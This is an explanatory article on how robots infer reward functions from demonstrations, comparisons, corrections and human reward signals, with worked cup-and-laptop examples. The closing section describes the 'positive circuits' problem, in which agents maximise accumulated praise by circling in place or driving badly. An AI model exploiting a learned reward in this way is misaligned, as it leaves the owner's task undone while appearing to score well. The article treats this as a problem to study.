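# Learning a robot's reward function from demonstrations and human feedback

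## What the robot is given and what it has to infer

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot infers what a person wants from what the person does. The robot represents those wants as a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action, and chooses its behaviour to make the total score over time as high as possible. Engineers usually write this rule by hand. That works for a game with points, but much less well for driving a car or carrying a drink, where people care about several things at once and can't say in numbers how much of one they would give up for another. Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They noted that in practice engineers tweak the function until the behaviour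 looks right.

A robot can infer its reward function from a person's demonstrations of the task and from the person's judgements of what the robot does. Inferring it from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. IRL assumes that the demonstrated behaviour is good and searches for a reward function that would make it so.

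### A cup, a table and a laptop

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The owner wants the cup to arrive soon and stay clear of the laptop, but has not told the arm about the laptop. Versions of this example recur throughout the field, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with one.

The state is the list of numbers the robot uses to describe the situation. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 numbers for a similar task, covering the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the objects and a person nearby. An action is a small movement of the arm. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, from picking up the cup to putting it down.

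Raw positions say little about what the owner cares about, so most methods first compute features from them. A feature is a measured quantity such as the tilt of the cup or its height above the table. For the laptop, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) uses horizontal distance within 0.3 metres and ignores height, since coffee over a keyboard is a bad idea at any altitude. The usual reward function is then a weighted sum:

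R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here s is the state, each φ is a feature, and each w is a weight, positive for things the person wants and negative for things the person dislikes. The robot can compute the features but has to infer the weights.

Suppose the owner's true weights are −0.1 for every second of travel and −0.75 for every second the cup spends above the laptop. The straight path takes five seconds, two of them above the laptop, and scores −0.5 − 1.5 = −2. A detour that never crosses the laptop scores higher, at −1, even though it takes ten seconds.

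These totals weight every second equally. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, making the total R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + ⋯. With γ at 0.9, a penalty ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of the same penalty now. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), whose tasks end after a fixed number of steps, omits the discount, as does the cup example.

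In both versions, a trajectory's total depends only on its feature totals, which makes the arithmetic easy. It also means that two runs with equal feature totals get equal scores whatever the weights are. If the features leave out the tilt of the cup, for example, no choice of weights can directly penalize a tilt that spills the coffee.

The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function. The robot is given the MDP\R, the features and whatever the person provides.

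### Why not copy the actions?

A robot could imitate a person without learning a reward function. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the actions that the person took in each state. It often works. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, cites a comparison in which human demonstrations solved manipulation tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods tested beside them could not. The survey also warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the robot meets in use. If they don't, a small error takes the arm to a state that no demonstration contains, where the policy has no example to follow, and the next error is larger. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes this drift as a well-known problem of imitation.

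If someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table, an arm that replays its old detour will avoid the spot where the laptop used to be and may then pass straight over the keyboard. An arm with the right weights measures the distance to the laptop's new position and plans a new path. Abbeel and Ng made the same point about motorway driving, where following the expert's trajectory fails because the traffic is different each time. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". It may even carry over to a different robot, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, since a preference about laptops does not depend on how many joints the arm has.

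All of this holds for the right reward function, or one close to it, but a reward function can fit the data well and still fail to transfer. In a test in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a copied policy behaved in ways that made little sense when moved to a new environment. So did a policy planned from a reward function that fitted the original behaviour perfectly but was otherwise arbitrary, and what it did had little to do with the expert's behaviour.

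### What a person can provide, and at what cost

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces to show how the task should go. The person can guide the arm by hand, steer it with a joystick, or work in virtual reality. A demonstration carries a lot of information, because it shows a whole run chosen from everything the person might have done, but it is hard to produce. In a 2019 account of its experiments, the Stanford AI Lab described a user with long experience of robots who steered an arm using a joystick with fewer directions than the arm had joints. The arm moved in jerks and never quite reached the goal. People who can demonstrate well may still demonstrate something other than what they want. For example, Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

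In a comparison, the robot shows two or more trajectories and the person picks the better one. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared the workload ratings of 12 people who answered comparisons with those of 12 others who guided an arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that chance could explain and that nearly disappeared when physical demand was excluded. Comparisons clearly take less physical effort, but whether they take less mental effort is still open, and a study with groups of 12 could easily miss a modest reduction.

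Comparisons are easy to answer, but each answer gives the robot little information. An answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit, so at best it rules out half of the reward functions that were equally likely before. According to Hwang and colleagues, learning a single reward function from comparisons alone often takes thousands of answers. In the Stanford experiments, users also had to wait about 45 seconds for the computer to prepare each question, and they did not find the system with comparisons easier to use than demonstrations alone, even though they struggled with the joystick.

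A supervisor reward is a number or a yes/no judgement that a person gives to an action or a run. Training a robot with these rewards while it acts is called interactive shaping, and the best-known method is TAMER. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) rates yes/no judgements as quick and easy to give but coarse, so the robot needs more of them. People apply finer scales inconsistently. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that its eight participants frequently gave different ratings to runs of comparable quality, though the rewards learned from their ratings did only slightly worse than those learned from simulated ratings.

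The last input is the physical correction, as when the arm heads for the laptop and the owner pushes it aside. Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their original path once the person let go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat it as evidence about what the person wants. A push addresses the specific error the robot is making, but the person has to stand by, watch and act in time. Pushes are also imprecise. Someone who shoves the arm away from the laptop may also lift it farther from the table, and a robot that treats the whole movement as intended will wrongly infer that the person wants the arm higher.

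Much of the research uses a program in place of the person, so it doesn't measure the effort of giving feedback. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, taught a real robot arm to keep a cup upright and avoid a laptop, with a simulated human giving the demonstrations and corrections in one controlled test. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, using datasets of 10,000 simulated items. Such experiments can show how much a kind of input teaches the robot, but not whether people would be willing to spend the time giving it.

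### Reward ambiguity

Suppose that in every demonstration in the cup example, the laptop stood near the edge of the table, away from the shortest path. The owner took that straight path each time, which lasted five seconds and never passed above the laptop.

One candidate reward function, "be quick", has weights of −0.1 for time and 0 for the laptop. Another, "be quick and avoid the laptop", has weights of −0.1 and −0.75. Both give the demonstrated path −0.5 and every slower path less, so they explain the demonstrations equally well, and ten more of the same kind would not help the robot choose between them. The two functions favor different paths only when somebody puts the laptop in the way. A robot using "be quick" then carries the coffee straight over the keyboard, because −0.5 beats the detour's −1, while a robot using the other function goes around.

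Many different reward functions can explain the same human data equally well, a problem known as reward ambiguity. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, already treated it as a key issue. Some of these functions are trivial. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of a reward of zero everywhere, which fits every demonstration because it makes any behaviour optimal. Others are harmless, such as the true function with all its weights doubled, which ranks every path the same way. The dangerous ones look sensible and match the owner's judgements in every scene so far. More data of the same sort does not remove them, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

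Ambiguity also arises when the laptop is near the path. In the case that Merker and colleagues describe, the person concentrates on keeping the cup level and passes the laptop at varying distances. The recorded movements are the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but had no attention to spare for it.

### A model of imperfect choices

So far the owner has always picked the best path. Real people slip, misjudge and get bored, and a robot that took every choice as perfect would have to reject the true reward function after the first mistake. The common remedy is the Boltzmann model, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

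P(choice) = exp(β × R(choice)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × R(option)) over all options

R is the total reward of an option, and β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person's choices follow their own reward function.

For example, the owner might compare the detour, with a reward of −1, to the straight path over the laptop, with a reward of −2. When β = 1, the paths have weights exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−2) = 0.135. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.503, gives probabilities of 0.73 for the detour and 0.27 for the straight path, so the owner would pick the lower-reward path about one time in four. At β = 0 the two paths are equally likely, and at β = 5 the owner picks the detour more than 99 times in 100.

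The robot uses the formula in the other direction. It sees the choice and asks how probable each candidate reward function makes it. If the owner prefers the detour, "be quick and avoid the laptop" had given that answer a probability of 0.73. Under "be quick" the rewards are −1 and −0.5, and the same answer had a probability of only 0.38. One comparison therefore favours the first candidate by nearly two to one, where any number of demonstrations with the laptop at the edge had left the two practically level. (Only practically: a careless owner with no interest in the laptop would stray over it now and then, so a long record of never doing so is faint evidence of caring.)

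Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one formula covers demonstrations and several kinds of feedback. In a comparison, the options are the trajectories shown to the person. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced, usually far too many to sum over, so methods approximate the sum. In a correction, the options are the possible pushes. For a reward or punishment, Jeon and colleagues treat approval as choosing the robot's trajectory and disapproval as choosing the one the person had expected, because experiments suggest that people judge a robot against their expectations.

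Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the robot cannot infer both the size of the weights and the person's reliability from choices alone, and someone has to fix one of them. Using a single β also assumes that people are equally careful about everything. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature its own coefficient. If the distracted owner's coefficient for the laptop is zero, every possible laptop weight makes the demonstrations equally probable, so the robot cannot learn that weight from them.

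In half an hour, an owner could give a few tiring demonstrations, make many quick judgements, or do some of each. The practical question is which to collect, in what order, and how to combine them into one estimate of the reward's weights.

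## Inferring a reward from demonstrations alone

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, where the robot knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in states that never came up. A reward function explains the policy if, in every state, the person's action leads to at least as much long-run total reward as any other action. If the number of states is finite, each requirement is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard solver can search for rewards that satisfy them all.

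A reward of zero everywhere also meets all these conditions, so Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the candidates. According to The Gradient, they still required the expert's policy to be optimal, but favoured rewards that put it well ahead of the next best policy. They also penalized large rewards, which tends to leave most states with zero reward. These tie-breakers are sensible, but the researchers chose them, so they carry no information about the expert. Ng and Russell's third algorithm worked from sampled trajectories instead of a complete policy.

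### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng require only that the robot do about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, without having to identify that function.

The weighted sum makes this possible, because a policy's expected total depends only on its average discounted feature totals. Abbeel and Ng call these averages the policy's feature expectations, written μ:

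μ(π) = the average, over runs of policy π, of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + ⋯

expected total reward of π = w · μ(π)

If the feature expectations of two policies are a small distance ε apart, their rewards differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to no more than 1. So the robot can forget about the true weights and look for a policy whose μ is close to the expert's. The algorithm runs as follows:

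1. Average the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations to estimate the expert's feature expectations, μE.
2. Pick any policy and compute its μ.
3. Find weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, t.
4. If t is at most ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its μ, and return to step 3.

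Step 3 is the inverse step, a guess at what the expert might be maximizing that the robot's policies so far have missed. One version of it is the same problem that a support vector machine solves, and it needs a quadratic-programming solver. The simpler projection version keeps a single point μ̄, which starts at the first policy's μ. After each new policy, the robot moves μ̄ along the line towards the new μ, to the spot nearest the expert:

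μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μ − μ̄), where λ = (μ − μ̄) · (μE − μ̄) ÷ (μ − μ̄) · (μ − μ̄)

The next weights are w = μE − μ̄, the direction in which the robot still falls short of the expert, and the stopping margin t is the length of w.

Usually no single policy reaches the point μ̄, so the robot mixes the policies it has found. At the start of each run, it draws one at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end.

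### A worked example

This example omits the discount and uses two features, the seconds the cup spends above bare table and the seconds above the laptop. The expert's demonstrations average (3, 1), while the robot's first, arbitrary policy gives (1, 3).

The first weights are (3, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −2), which reward bare table and penalize the laptop. The margin is √8, or about 2.83, so the robot continues. The best policy for these weights stays off the laptop and gives (4, 0). Projecting the expert onto the line from (1, 3) to (4, 0) gives λ = 12 ÷ 18 = 2/3, and μ̄ becomes (1, 3) + 2/3 × (3, −3) = (3, 1). The margin is now zero. A robot that follows the first policy in one third of its runs and the second in two thirds matches the expert exactly.

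The robot matches the expert only on average, and no single run looks like the expert's. In two of every three runs it avoids the laptop completely, and in the other it spends three seconds above the keyboard, which averages to one second per run.

The weights (2, −2) aren't necessarily the expert's either. Under them the demonstrations score 4 and the second policy scores 8, so an expert with these weights would have made a mistake. For (3, 1) to be at least as good as both (1, 3) and (4, 0), the two weights must be equal, and then all three policies tie. The demonstrations therefore fit an expert who doesn't care where the cup goes, or one who does care and made a mistake. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the true reward. Their guarantee covers performance, which is the same in both cases.

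They also offer another way to finish, in which a designer looks through the policies found along the way and chooses one. Whatever the true weights are, at least one of these policies does nearly as well as the expert or better. An owner who cares about the laptop would pick (4, 0) and get a robot that does the job better than it was done in the demonstrations. That choice is a second source of information, because it is a human judgement of the robot's behaviour that the demonstrations did not contain.

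### Rounds and demonstrations

With k features, each between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows no faster than

k ÷ ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k ÷ ((1 − γ)ε))

and that the robot comes within ε of the expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k ÷ (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k ÷ δ)

The quantity ε(1 − γ) is the permitted error as a fraction of the largest total that any policy could earn. For three features, an error of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 2,900 demonstrations, which is more than any owner will provide. But the bound is a worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire later gave an algorithm for which the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of k. They believed that this part of their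 analysis also applied to Abbeel and Ng's method.

More demonstrations give a better estimate of the expert's average behavior, and the bound applies only to that estimate. If the expert habitually does something unwanted, the robot will learn that habit more precisely from more demonstrations.

### Grids, cars and a helicopter

Abbeel and Ng first tried the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time, and the simulated expert followed the optimal policy. They compared IRL with a robot that copied the expert's action in squares where it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere, and with two that learned the expert's usual actions in each region. IRL needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, and fewer still when Abbeel and Ng told it which regions carried rewards. The comparison somewhat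 favours IRL, because its features fitted the true reward exactly, while the copying robot could not generalize from one square to another.

The second test was a driving simulator in which the car moves faster than all the others on a motorway. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm used 15 features describing the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. In the "nice" style, the driver hit nobody and spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane. The learned policy also spent 60 per cent of the time there and almost never collided. In the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the driver was colliding 12 per cent of the time and the learned policy 13 per cent. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty style.

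This was an impressive result from two minutes of data, although other aspects of the driving matched less closely. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32 per cent for the learned policy. Abbeel and Ng also picked each policy by inspection after 30 rounds. They had no true reward to score against, so they could judge the result only by how similar the driving looked.

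This algorithm played a smaller part in later helicopter stunt flights than people often think. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, recorded a human pilot and ran the IRL algorithm to set the trade-off between 24 features. The weights it produced along the way were often unsafe to fly, so the researchers instead adjusted the weights by hand, raising or lowering those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it had not done in the pilot's flips, and they increased the penalty on rapid control changes until the oscillation stopped.

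Intermediate weights can be dangerous, as the cup example suggests. They are chosen to correct the last policy's error, and the best policy for them can overshoot. The overshoot from (1, 3) to (4, 0) happens to be good for the laptop, but an overshoot could crash a helicopter.

Syed and Schapire found a different weakness in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Because it matches the expert, the robot performs about as well as the expert, even when the expert is bad. Syed and Schapire built a similar driving simulator and gave it a deliberately terrible expert, who drove slowly and averaged 2.23 collisions per second. The car trained with Abbeel and Ng's method collided at exactly the same rate, while the car trained with their own algorithm drove at medium speed and hit nothing. Syed and Schapire's algorithm treats learning as a game against an opponent who picks the least favourable weights, and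 it assumes that people already know which features are good and which are bad.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm reached the same speed, again with zero collisions, when it had no demonstrations at all, so the result came from knowing in advance which features were good and which were bad. When nobody knows whether a feature is good or bad, they advise including both the feature and its negative. If every feature is handled this way, their method goes back to mimicking the expert.

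### Maximum-entropy IRL

In the cup example, a mixture of two policies matched the expert without ever doing what the expert did. Many other mixtures would have matched as well, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principled way to choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits to nothing beyond the match. That distribution turns out to be the Boltzmann model with whole paths as the options and β fixed at 1, so a path's probability is proportional to exp(w · f), where f is the path's list of feature totals. To find w, the robot starts with any weights, computes the feature totals that the model expects, and adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference:

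change in w ∝ (expert's average features) − (features expected under the model)

When the two agree, the weights stop changing and the robot has matched the expert, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee carries over.

Suppose that only three paths are available, each lasting four seconds, and that they spend 0, 1 and 3 seconds above the laptop. The maximum-entropy distribution with an average of one second gives them probabilities of 0.436, 0.346 and 0.218. The robot might now take the expert's path, and the path that spends 3 seconds above the laptop has become the least likely. With the weights that produce these probabilities, a second above the laptop earns 0.23 less reward than a second above bare table. Under this model, then, the expert mildly dislikes going above the laptop, and the second spent there was a lapse.

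Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for assuming the fastest route and 77.7 per cent for the best competing IRL model. The gain over other IRL methods was statistically reliable but small. The test also involved only predicting human drivers' routes, and no robot had to act on the predictions.

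The original method handles chance events only approximately, by assuming they have little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, accounts for what the person could have known at each step. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### Keeping a distribution over rewards

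Maximum-entropy IRL puts probabilities on paths but still returns one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put probabilities on the reward functions themselves. The robot starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward function is before any demonstration, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × exp(α × the sum of Q(s, a) over the observed steps) ÷ Z(R)

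Q(s, a) is the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Like β, the coefficient α allows for mistakes by the expert, and Z(R) makes the probabilities of the possible actions add up to one. The prior can include whatever people know in advance, for example that most states carry no reward or that a few goal states carry a lot. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm picks the most probable reward function under a particular prior that assumes most states carry no reward.

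Scoring one action at a time can make equally good routes unequally likely, which Ziebart and colleagues illustrate with three such routes. Suppose the first junction offers a choice between one complete route and a road that later splits into the other two. The action model gives the first route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, while the path model gives each a third. Bayesian inference doesn't require the action model, so a robot can use Ziebart's path probabilities in the same formula.

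Exact calculation is rarely feasible, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm samples reward functions using a random walk that visits probable ones more often. In their tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, it came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. The experts were simulated learners that performed somewhat below optimal.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot uncertain about the reward minimizes its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the average reward function. In the earlier cup example, the demonstrations fit both "be quick" and "be quick and avoid the laptop" equally well. If the robot gives each a probability of one half, the average laptop weight is −0.375. The straight path over the laptop then scores −0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25, and the detour scores −1. The robot therefore takes the detour, though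 it has no evidence that the owner cares about the laptop. A method that had to pick one candidate might have picked "be quick" and sent the robot over the laptop.

The robot can use later feedback in the same way, taking the distribution after the demonstrations as its prior and multiplying by the likelihood of the new evidence. The owner's earlier choice of the detour favoured "be quick and avoid the laptop" by nearly two to one, so it changes the probabilities from even to 0.66 and 0.34. A single weight vector doesn't record how strongly the demonstrations supported it. With only that vector, the robot can't tell whether one contrary answer should change the weights slightly or overturn them. To decide, it would have to keep the demonstrations and refit the weights from scratch.

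### Where demonstrations fall short

All these methods infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, using a model of how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the true relationship is far too complex for any simple model to capture. With robot arms, the first problem is that people have trouble controlling the arm. An algorithm that treated the joystick runs in the Stanford tests as exactly what people wanted would infer that they preferred jerky motion and stopping short.

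In the three-path example, the inferred penalty is sensitive to how steady the owner's hand is. When the owner's runs averaged one second above the laptop, the penalty was 0.23 per second. With a steadier hand and an average of half a second, the same calculation gives 0.75, though the owner may feel the same about the laptop in both cases. A lower β would allow for a shakier hand, but someone would have to know how shaky it was, and lowering β can't correct an error that always goes in the same direction.

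Adding demonstrators does not necessarily improve the learned reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, good or bad. They tested this on a grid with 20 portals that jump to another square. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the other 19. Together, 20 demonstrators knew how to use every portal, but at any given portal 19 of them got it wrong. Kim and colleagues measured how far the optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward, with zero as the ideal. For maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with all 20.

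Their own method reduced it from 0.389 to 0.043. It takes a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal and keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. One expert on one portal can rule out a reward that the other 19 would have favored. In practice nobody knows the limits, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. The method also needs at least one demonstrator to get each thing right. If every operator swings the arm over the laptop because the joystick makes that hard to avoid, no demonstration shows the correct motion.

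States that nobody visits are a separate problem because demonstrations provide little information about them. A reward function can assign these states high reward without contradicting the data. Kim and colleagues can add a penalty to prevent this, which assumes that people had reasons for avoiding those states. This is often true, but in the runs where the laptop stood at the edge of the table, the owner stayed away from it only because it was out of the way.

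### IRL on real robots in 2026

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* still describes most IRL algorithms as a loop of two coupled steps, much like the 2004 loop. The loop was long too slow for real robots because it has to learn a reward and a policy at once and could need thousands of runs.

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) reduced training time on a real robot arm to under 40 minutes. The arm learned from camera recordings of demonstrations, with no record of the actions. A neural network learns a reward that scores what happens in the demonstrations higher than what the robot does, while the robot learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans for a high score. The arm succeeded in 82 per cent of trials at picking up and placing an object, compared with 12 per cent for behaviour cloning,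 which used the same demonstrations and their actions. A reinforcement-learning method with a hand-written reward never succeeded.

The 82 per cent success rate comes from the best saved version of each training run, which the researchers chose afterwards by checking success. The final versions averaged 68 per cent. On block pushing, the final versions succeeded 62 per cent of the time and behaviour cloning 94 per cent, so copying remains hard to beat where the demonstrations cover the task well. These results show that IRL can now train a real robot quickly. However, the researchers measured task success and not whether the reward matched what the person wanted, so the results don't show that a robot using the learned reward would keep the cup away from a laptop that had moved.

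In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learn a reward function from five demonstrations. They argue that classical IRL usually needs ready-made features, strong assumptions or many demonstrations. Their system tracks the relevant objects on camera, uses a language model to write a short program that measures progress from the objects' movements, and fits the program's numerical parameters to the demonstrations. On a real robot arm, the same reward still worked when they changed the objects, their positions or the camera angle. The language model and the tracking software supply much of the knowledge that would otherwise have to come from more demonstrations.

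The five demonstrations also have a narrower job than in the cup example. The learned program φ only adds a term to a reward R that already exists:

R′ = R + γφ(next state) − φ(current state)

This form, known as potential-based shaping, speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. R is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. The robot learns to recognize progress from the demonstrations, but it still needs another source to tell it whether it succeeded.

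## Learning from a supervisor's rewards alone

Besides telling the robot whether it succeeded, the owner can give feedback while it works, pressing one key when the arm moves well and another when it moves badly. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that learns from such key presses alone. Like Abbeel and Ng, they start from an MDP\R. The person only has to recognize when the task is going well, not be able to do it. Most people can't fly a simulated helicopter, for example, but they can watch one and judge how well it is flying.

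### How TAMER works

TAMER assumes that the person follows some rule H(s, a) when rewarding action a in state s. The robot learns an estimate of that rule, Ĥ(s, a), which in the 2009 experiments was a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s, a). At each time step, the robot does the following:

1. Add up the rewards, h, that the person has given since the last step. If h is zero, go to step 4.
2. Divide the credit for h among the recent steps, according to how likely the person was to be reacting to each one.
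3. Adjust the weights so that the prediction for those steps moves closer to h.
4. Take the action with the highest Ĥ in the current state.

Step 2 is there because people react late. By the time the owner has pressed a key, a fast arm has made several more movements. Knox and Stone describe the delay with a probability density f. If a step began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the person was reacting to that step:

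cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The credits add up to one, and f is zero below 0.2 seconds because nobody reacts faster than that. In one test, each step lasted about 0.15 seconds and the delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the key press came just as a step ended, that step got no credit, the one before it got 0.25, and the two before that got 0.375 each.

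The robot then averages the features of those steps, using the credits as weights, and corrects its prediction with a learning rate α:

φ̄ = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + ⋯

w ← w + α(h − w · φ̄)φ̄

Suppose the cup was above the laptop during the two oldest of those steps and the owner pressed the "bad" key, so h = −1. With a single feature that is 1 above the laptop and 0 elsewhere, φ̄ is 0.75. If the weight starts at zero and α is 0.2, the weight drops to −0.15. A second key press under the same conditions takes it to −0.28, a slightly smaller change because the robot now predicts part of the criticism. The robot only needs Ĥ to rank the actions in the same order as H, so the weight doesn't have to reach the exact value that would reproduce the owner's rewards.

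The 2009 version does not learn when the person gives no feedback, since they may have looked away or stopped training. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) describe a later version in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*. It labels each step with the sum of that step's shares of all the rewards and fits the model to each step separately.

TAMER doesn't need random exploration either, as long as the trainer knows which actions are good. If the robot keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps punishing it until that action's predicted reward falls below that of another action. The robot then tries the other action.

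### Fast learning from untrained teachers

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and at least a quarter of them could not program. After two practice runs, their programs cleared an average of 66 lines a game by the third game. Fully automatic methods eventually did far better. One genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines, but it took 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, programs trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned automatic learner for the first five attempts, and then the automatic learner caught up. Human rewards sped up early learning, but Knox and Stone concluded that automatic learning was better at reaching the highest final performance.

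*Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that could learn from screen images. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training it to play the Atari game Bowling, and it ended up outscoring most of them. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) reports that TAMER also worked on a physical robot, Nexi, which was trained to follow the trainer or to keep away.

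### The praise loop

A robot using TAMER chooses each action by the reward it expects for that action alone, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. With an ordinary reward function, the robot could then take a small reward now and miss a large one later. Knox and Stone justify the choice on the grounds that the person giving the rewards has already thought about the consequences. An owner who sees the arm start on a detour praises the first movement because of where it leads. Ĥ therefore corresponds to Q(s, a) in Bayesian IRL, the long-run value of an action, and a robot that added up Ĥ over future steps would count the same consequences repeatedly.

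Adding up human rewards also does more damage because people praise more than they punish. Among 46 people who had trained TAMER on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their programs couldn't clear ten lines a game.

Suppose the owner gives praise worth 0.2 a step for keeping the cup level, even when the arm is carrying it in circles. Putting the cup down at its destination earns 5 and ends the task. The value of circling forever is

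0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + ⋯ = 0.2 ÷ (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth 20, more than the 5 for putting the cup down, so the arm never puts it down. At 0.7, circling is worth only 0.67 and the arm finishes the job. The two options are equal at 0.96. If the owner also gives a reward of 0.2 for each step towards the destination, the distance left to travel does not affect which option is worth more. Without discounting, circling has infinite value, so no final reward is large enough.

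In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem. They ran a learning algorithm with different discount factors on 19 reward models, each produced by a different person training Mountain Car. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible driving, and with 0.99, 18 did, because the cars collected more predicted reward as their driving got worse.

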